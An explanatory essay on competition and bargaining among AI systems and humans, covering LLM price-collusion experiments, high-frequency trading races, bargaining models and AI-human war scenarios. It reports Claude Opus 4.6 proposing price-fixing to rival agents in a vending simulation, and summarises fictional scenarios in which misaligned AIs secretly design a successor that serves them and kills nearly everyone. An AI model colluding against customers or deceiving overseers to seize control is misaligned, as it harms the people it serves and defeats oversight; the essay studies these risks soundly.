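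Experiments with AI have so far found more collusion than ruinous competition. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language-model agents set prices for competing firms. They told the agents to aim for long-run profit and did not suggest that they collude. The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices considerably.

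Agents that can communicate may collude openly. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulation in which agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposed common prices to its three competitors, who agreed and raised theirs. This single case shows that such agents can agree on prices, but not how often they would.

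For the sellers, this is the good outcome, in which they keep both their shares and their total profit. It somewhat supports Kosoy's hope that AI systems could learn to cooperate, although these agents did so at their customers' expense. Prices are also easy to observe and match, which may not be true of a secret weapons programme or a fleet of probes.

### A race measured in millionths of a second

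In share trading, competitors have spent heavily to match each other, with much less benefit to anyone else. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied the best-known example in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. When one price jumps, the other is briefly out of date. The first trader to react can buy or sell at the old price for an almost certain profit, and slower traders get nothing.

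Traders spent heavily to be first. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million. It cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

From 2005 to 2011, the duration of the typical opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed. Competition had therefore raised the speed a trader needed to win, while leaving the incentive to invest in still more speed as strong as before.

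In the economists' model, the trading firms are in a Prisoners' Dilemma, and they keep entering the race until their total spending on speed equals the value of the prizes. Ordinary investors pay for this, because those who offer the prices that fast traders exploit cover their expected losses by charging everyone slightly more to trade.

A firm that buys the same microwave link as its rivals has succeeded at strategy-stealing, and they all keep their chances of winning. Unlike the buyers in the Cournot market, investors don't receive what the firms spend. More accurate prices are useful, but it is hard to see who benefits when a price in New York is correct a few thousandths of a second earlier.

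The whole race is hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the traders who arrived too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill avoided this problem by using records of every message sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had about one race a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead.

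The average race was worth about £2, but races made up around a fifth of all trading. The researchers estimated that eliminating races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets.

The $5 billion is an estimate of the prizes, not of what firms spend to win them. If the 2015 model is right, firms spend about as much as the prizes are worth. But six firms accounted for more than 80% of the race wins and losses in London, and a small group of established firms may keep part of the prize as profit. Six equal rivals would spend five sixths of the prize, according to the formula for a rent-seeking contest. Any profit they keep is a transfer from investors, so only the money they spend on the race reduces overall welfare.

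## An agreement not to burn resources

Firms that race each other to trade shares would all save money if they agreed to stop paying for faster links. Carlsmith calls this kind of competition a negative-sum dynamic, because it leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. His own examples are arms races and space colonists burning resources to outrun each other.

He distinguishes this from cases where good values are at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything. A group that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one without such scruples. People who have to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness that their rivals lack. A group that doesn't care whether its values change over time doesn't have to use resources to preserve them.

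Coordination can prevent the waste, since nobody wants it. But it can't remove a disadvantage that comes from a group's own values, and a locust wouldn't agree to stop burning resources anyway. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic about avoiding many negative-sum dynamics and more worried about values that can't compete.

In practice the two problems overlap. A group's weaknesses affect what it would get if negotiations failed, and therefore the terms it can obtain. An agreement could end all the waste and still be a bad deal for the people with good values.

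### What an agreement can guarantee

Taylor's theorem says nothing about the total, so a guarantee about absolute outcomes needs other premises. Standard bargaining theory suggests a candidate. Call what each party would get without an agreement its disagreement payoff, and suppose that four conditions hold:

- The parties can bind themselves to an agreement and check that the others comply.
- Everyone knows everyone's disagreement payoff.
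- The parties can divide the stakes in any proportion.
- Each party wants resources for itself, and none values burning them.

One party then makes a single offer, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The result is efficient, and nobody gets less than their disagreement payoff.

The others will accept any offer that gives them at least what they would get without an agreement, so the proposer offers them that much, or slightly more, and keeps the rest. Burning resources would leave less for the proposer, so it proposes that nobody burn anything.

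The need to divide the stakes is less restrictive than it seems, because the parties can hold a lottery, as Christiano suggests, for anything they can't split, such as a throne.

This guarantee is weaker than Taylor's in one respect. Her coalition can secure its share whatever its rivals do, but an agreement needs everyone's consent, so a single party that is irrational, or that likes burning resources, can prevent it. The agreement also guarantees each party only what it could have got by fighting, which may be much more or much less than its share of the original resources.

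### Settling the galaxy contest

In the galaxy contest between owners of 0.99 and 0.01, the large side gets 1.80 by fighting and the small side gets 0.10. Together they burn 0.10, so an agreement not to burn resources can save them at most 0.10 in total.

| Outcome | Large side | Small side | Total | Large side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 94.7% |
| The large side makes the offer | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 95% |
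| They split the savings equally | 1.85 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 92.5% |
| The small side makes the offer | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 90% |
| Proportional split | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 99% |

Any settlement gives the small side between 0.10 and 0.20, which is five to ten times its proportional share. If the two sides split the savings equally, the large side ends up with a smaller share than if they had fought, but with more resources.

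This is still a good guarantee for the large side, which gets at least 1.80. That is about 91% of what a proportional split would give it, and nearly twice the 0.99 it would have after copying its rival.

The guarantee is less reliable with many parties. Suppose a hundred equal owners negotiate, each starting with 0.01. If they all fight separately, each ends up with 0.0101, and if they all agree to share equally, each gets 0.02. If 99 agree and one refuses, the 99 compete as a single side, so the one that refused gets 0.10 while the others get about 0.018 each. Each owner therefore does best if it refuses and the other 99 agree.

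The 99 could threaten to cancel the whole agreement unless everyone signs. The threat would work if they had committed to it beforehand. Otherwise, the holdout knows they would rather keep 0.018 each than go back to 0.0101.

Binding commitments can also make things worse, because a party can use them to make threats. If the small side could bind itself in advance to destroy both galaxies unless it got half, everyone's disagreement payoff would be zero. The theorem would still hold, but the large side's guarantee would be worthless. The large side could instead bind itself first to copying in proportion, which would push the small side down to about 0.02. So the theorem protects a group's welfare only if nobody can use a threat to change the disagreement payoffs before bargaining starts.

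### Why rational parties may still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) describe the "inefficiency puzzle of war", the question of why intelligent, rational actors would leave themselves all worse off than they could be. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

The usual answer comes from a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to a conflict between humans and AI systems that have different goals and roughly equal power. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the pot. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if A's share is between

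p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The gap between these two numbers is d, so the more a war would destroy, the wider the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot.

Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the pot, and A thinks its chance of winning is 70%, while B thinks A's chance is only 40%. Each side wants at least what it expects to get from fighting, which is 0.56 of the original pot for A and 0.48 for B. These add up to more than the whole pot, so no deal is possible. The same happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points in this example. If war would destroy half the pot or more, optimism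 about the odds can't rule out a deal.

The same thing could happen in the galaxy contest. If the small side believes that success depends only weakly on burning, with a decisiveness of 0.5, it expects to end up with 0.25 galaxies. If the large side believes the decisiveness is 1, it expects 1.80. These expectations add up to 2.05 galaxies, so no split of the two galaxies can give both sides what they expect.

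They can't always fix this by talking, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Sharing honest evidence can also leave a side more vulnerable. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the United States, which might make its weapons easier to destroy by proving that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal, especially when the balance of power is changing. Suppose A and B dispute a pot of 1 today and a pot of 10 later. A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance later. The winner of a war today takes both pots, less the fifth that war destroys, so A expects 6.16 from fighting now. If A waits, B can later insist on 5.6 of the second pot, because B would expect that much from a war then. Even if B gives up all of today's pot, A gets at most 5.4.

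A will therefore attack, although both would prefer a peace that gave 7 to A and 4 to B. B expects only 2.64 from the war, so it would promise A this split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it became stronger.

Goldstein thinks such shifts are likely between humans and AI because AI abilities may grow quickly and in jumps. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, so sudden ones are more dangerous.

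Some deals shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are agreements about whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off switch. A settlement in the galaxy contest has the same effect. If the small side settles for 0.15 of the second galaxy and then competes for a third, it can expect to win 0.39 of the third by fighting, compared with 0.32 if the two sides had fought over the second instead of settling. A large side that bargained over one galaxy at a time would keep conceding more, so it needs an agreement that covers all of them.

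### What better AI could remove

More capable AI advisers could help with several of these problems by handling more complicated negotiations and forecasting better. Some wars start because leaders misjudge what they are getting into. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood that they were starting a total war.

Cryptography might let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. Governments could also deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Assadi mentions a proposal for rivals to jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement on their makers.

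A 2015 programming contest shows why building something with a rival is risky. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection code that secretly cheated but looked harmless to expert reviewers. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a real warhead, so a country using it could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Assadi also doubts that AI systems will necessarily find it easy to trust each other. If they resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to read as our brains are for us, so exchanging code might not prove their intentions, as people often imagine it would. Technology could favour deception as much as transparency.

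Goldstein expects disagreement about the odds to be worse than usual in a conflict between humans and AI. There has never been such a war, AI abilities are hard to measure, and each side may analyse the evidence differently. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. His remedies include measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow.

Alignment doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AI systems which try to do what their overseers want could still enter conflicts the overseers wouldn't endorse. The systems might be bad at cooperating, like the AIs that ran companies for their boards, or misunderstand what their overseers would concede.

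Better bargaining also doesn't help when a party doesn't mind the losses from conflict. Clifton and colleagues warn that a conflict that is harmful by our standards might not be harmful by an AI's. In that case, the AI isn't making a mistake that more intelligence would correct.

### A treaty enforced by a new AI

The most ambitious solution to the problem of trust appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. In it, America and China each have a superintelligent AI and are building highly destructive weapons. They agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish.

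According to the scenario, this could work in principle once people know how to align superintelligent AI, because anyone who can align an AI with a set of instructions can also align it with a treaty. The two sides would gradually switch to an AI aligned with the treaty while watching each other, so neither would have to rely on the other's goodwill. If one side broke the agreement when the switch was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that had already switched, as well as its rival. Later, the new AI would search for any hidden data centres.

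In the story, however, the old AIs were both misaligned, and they design Consensus-1 to serve themselves rather than people. It is a real compromise that spares them a war, but Consensus-1 has no rival left to stop it, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. The agreement is efficient for the AIs that made it but gives nothing to the humans they were meant to represent.

A 2026 follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has a happier ending that closely fits the candidate theorem. Two misaligned AIs threaten war against the United States and its aligned AI, Elara-3. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, but negotiate rights to 75% of space, leaving Elara-3 and its human allies with Earth and the other 25%.

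The weaker opponent gets so much because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and, like the humans it represents, would rather accept less than risk everything. Similarly, in the button game, the player who cared more about avoiding disaster surrendered. The agreement avoids a war that might have destroyed everything, but people lose three quarters of space to the opponent.

The treaty also does a lot of harm on Earth. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, countries have to shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI until they can make chips that run only Consensus-1. The economy is in disarray for months, and governments need stifling surveillance to find hidden computers and laboratories.

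We can't judge from stories like these how likely such a deal is. The second follows a branch where the deal holds, which was chosen partly because it was easier to model. But the stories do show a serious weakness in the deal, since people who can't check what the enforcer wants have to trust the AIs that built it.

The same group has since recommended a more cautious agreement. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, America and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement of AI. Superintelligence therefore arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also calls for more transparency from AI companies and for spreading power across more companies and countries. This could help bargaining as well as safety, since slower progress makes sudden shifts in power less likely.

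### Deterrence

Parties who expect to meet again may be able to keep an agreement without an enforcer. Suppose two equal owners repeat the galaxy contest, starting each round with the same holdings and a new galaxy to divide. If neither burns resources, each gets 1 per round. An owner who breaks the agreement by burning a tiny amount gets almost 1.5 in that round, but if the other then fights in every later round, each gets only 0.75. Breaking the agreement gains almost 0.5 once and loses 0.25 in each later round, so it isn't worthwhile for an owner who expects at least two more rounds.

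The small side in the unequal contest is much harder to deter. If the two sides have agreed to split the savings equally, the small side gets 0.15 per round. It could take almost the whole new galaxy once, ending that round with 1.01, and still get 0.10 in every later round of fighting. The prospect of fighting would deter it only if it expected more than seventeen further rounds. Under a proportional split it would get only 0.02 per round, less than it would get by fighting, so that prospect wouldn't deter it at all.

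Deterrence also requires each side to notice a violation soon enough to respond, which rivals millions of light-years apart couldn't do. And as colonists run out of new galaxies to claim, they have less future cooperation to lose.

Such an agreement is easier to keep if the rivals are few and can see what the others do. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited the number of licences in the 1970s and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at each. They enforced this without any outside authority. In the market experiments, pairs of firms also learned to cooperate, while groups of four did not.

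The parties also need to agree on what counts as a violation. Goldstein points out that countries at war often limit the fighting by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Humans and AI might have fewer of these in common, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory.

In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, which means both could want a limited war and still end up in a total one.

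### Stopping the minority

Christiano suggests that a large majority can often just stop a minority, in which case it doesn't need the minority's consent. Suppose the large side in the galaxy contest could prevent the small side from competing, and still gave it its proportional share of 0.02. If prevention used up less than 0.13 galaxies, the large side would keep more than by splitting the savings from an agreement. It might not have to use up even that much, because a small side that expected to be stopped would have little reason to refuse a proportional split.

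So this approach could preserve both the majority's share and most of the total. It could also work against locusts, which no agreement can. But the majority would first have to act together, and each member may prefer to leave the burden to others. The approach would also fail against a minority that could believably threaten to destroy everything. And if it succeeded, the majority would have no reason, under this argument, to leave the minority even its 0.02.

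Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of control over competition. Besides a ban on creating locusts, this might mean limits on space colonization, reproduction, technology and military power. He compares such control to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so they wouldn't overthrow him.

Carlsmith worries that people judge such control by their favourite version of it, when they might get totalitarian rule or stagnation instead. The controllers would also need extraordinary foresight, since new conflicts could arise among them. An audience member suggested banning only locusts and leaving everyone else alone. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if very few value systems turned out to be dangerous in this way.

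Another listener asked what would happen if a civilization that had suppressed competition met aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepted that the civilization would probably lose or be drawn into a wasteful arms race. But he guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

### A future that nobody chose

Assadi's paper is about how humanity might avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it.

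Assadi finds it hard to see how we could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. A majority that permanently controlled everyone else would amount to a world government. Treaty-enforcing AI and deterrence are ways to coordinate without one, although an enforcer as powerful as Consensus-1 would be hard to tell apart from a government. A strong advantage for defence would let people ignore their competitors without agreeing on anything.

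If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Suppose someone thinks world government has a 30% chance, and coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government. If they also adopt Greenblatt's 80% for defence, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 7%. To get it down to 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident that each safeguard would work if the previous ones had failed.

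This is only a minimum, because any of the safeguards could exist but not be used well or not last. A world government that survived for a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time that remains. The calculation also leaves out extinction, and Assadi doesn't try to settle how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

Of the three, defence is the least demanding for people who distrust both treaties and governments, but it wouldn't stop a wasteful race for unclaimed stars.
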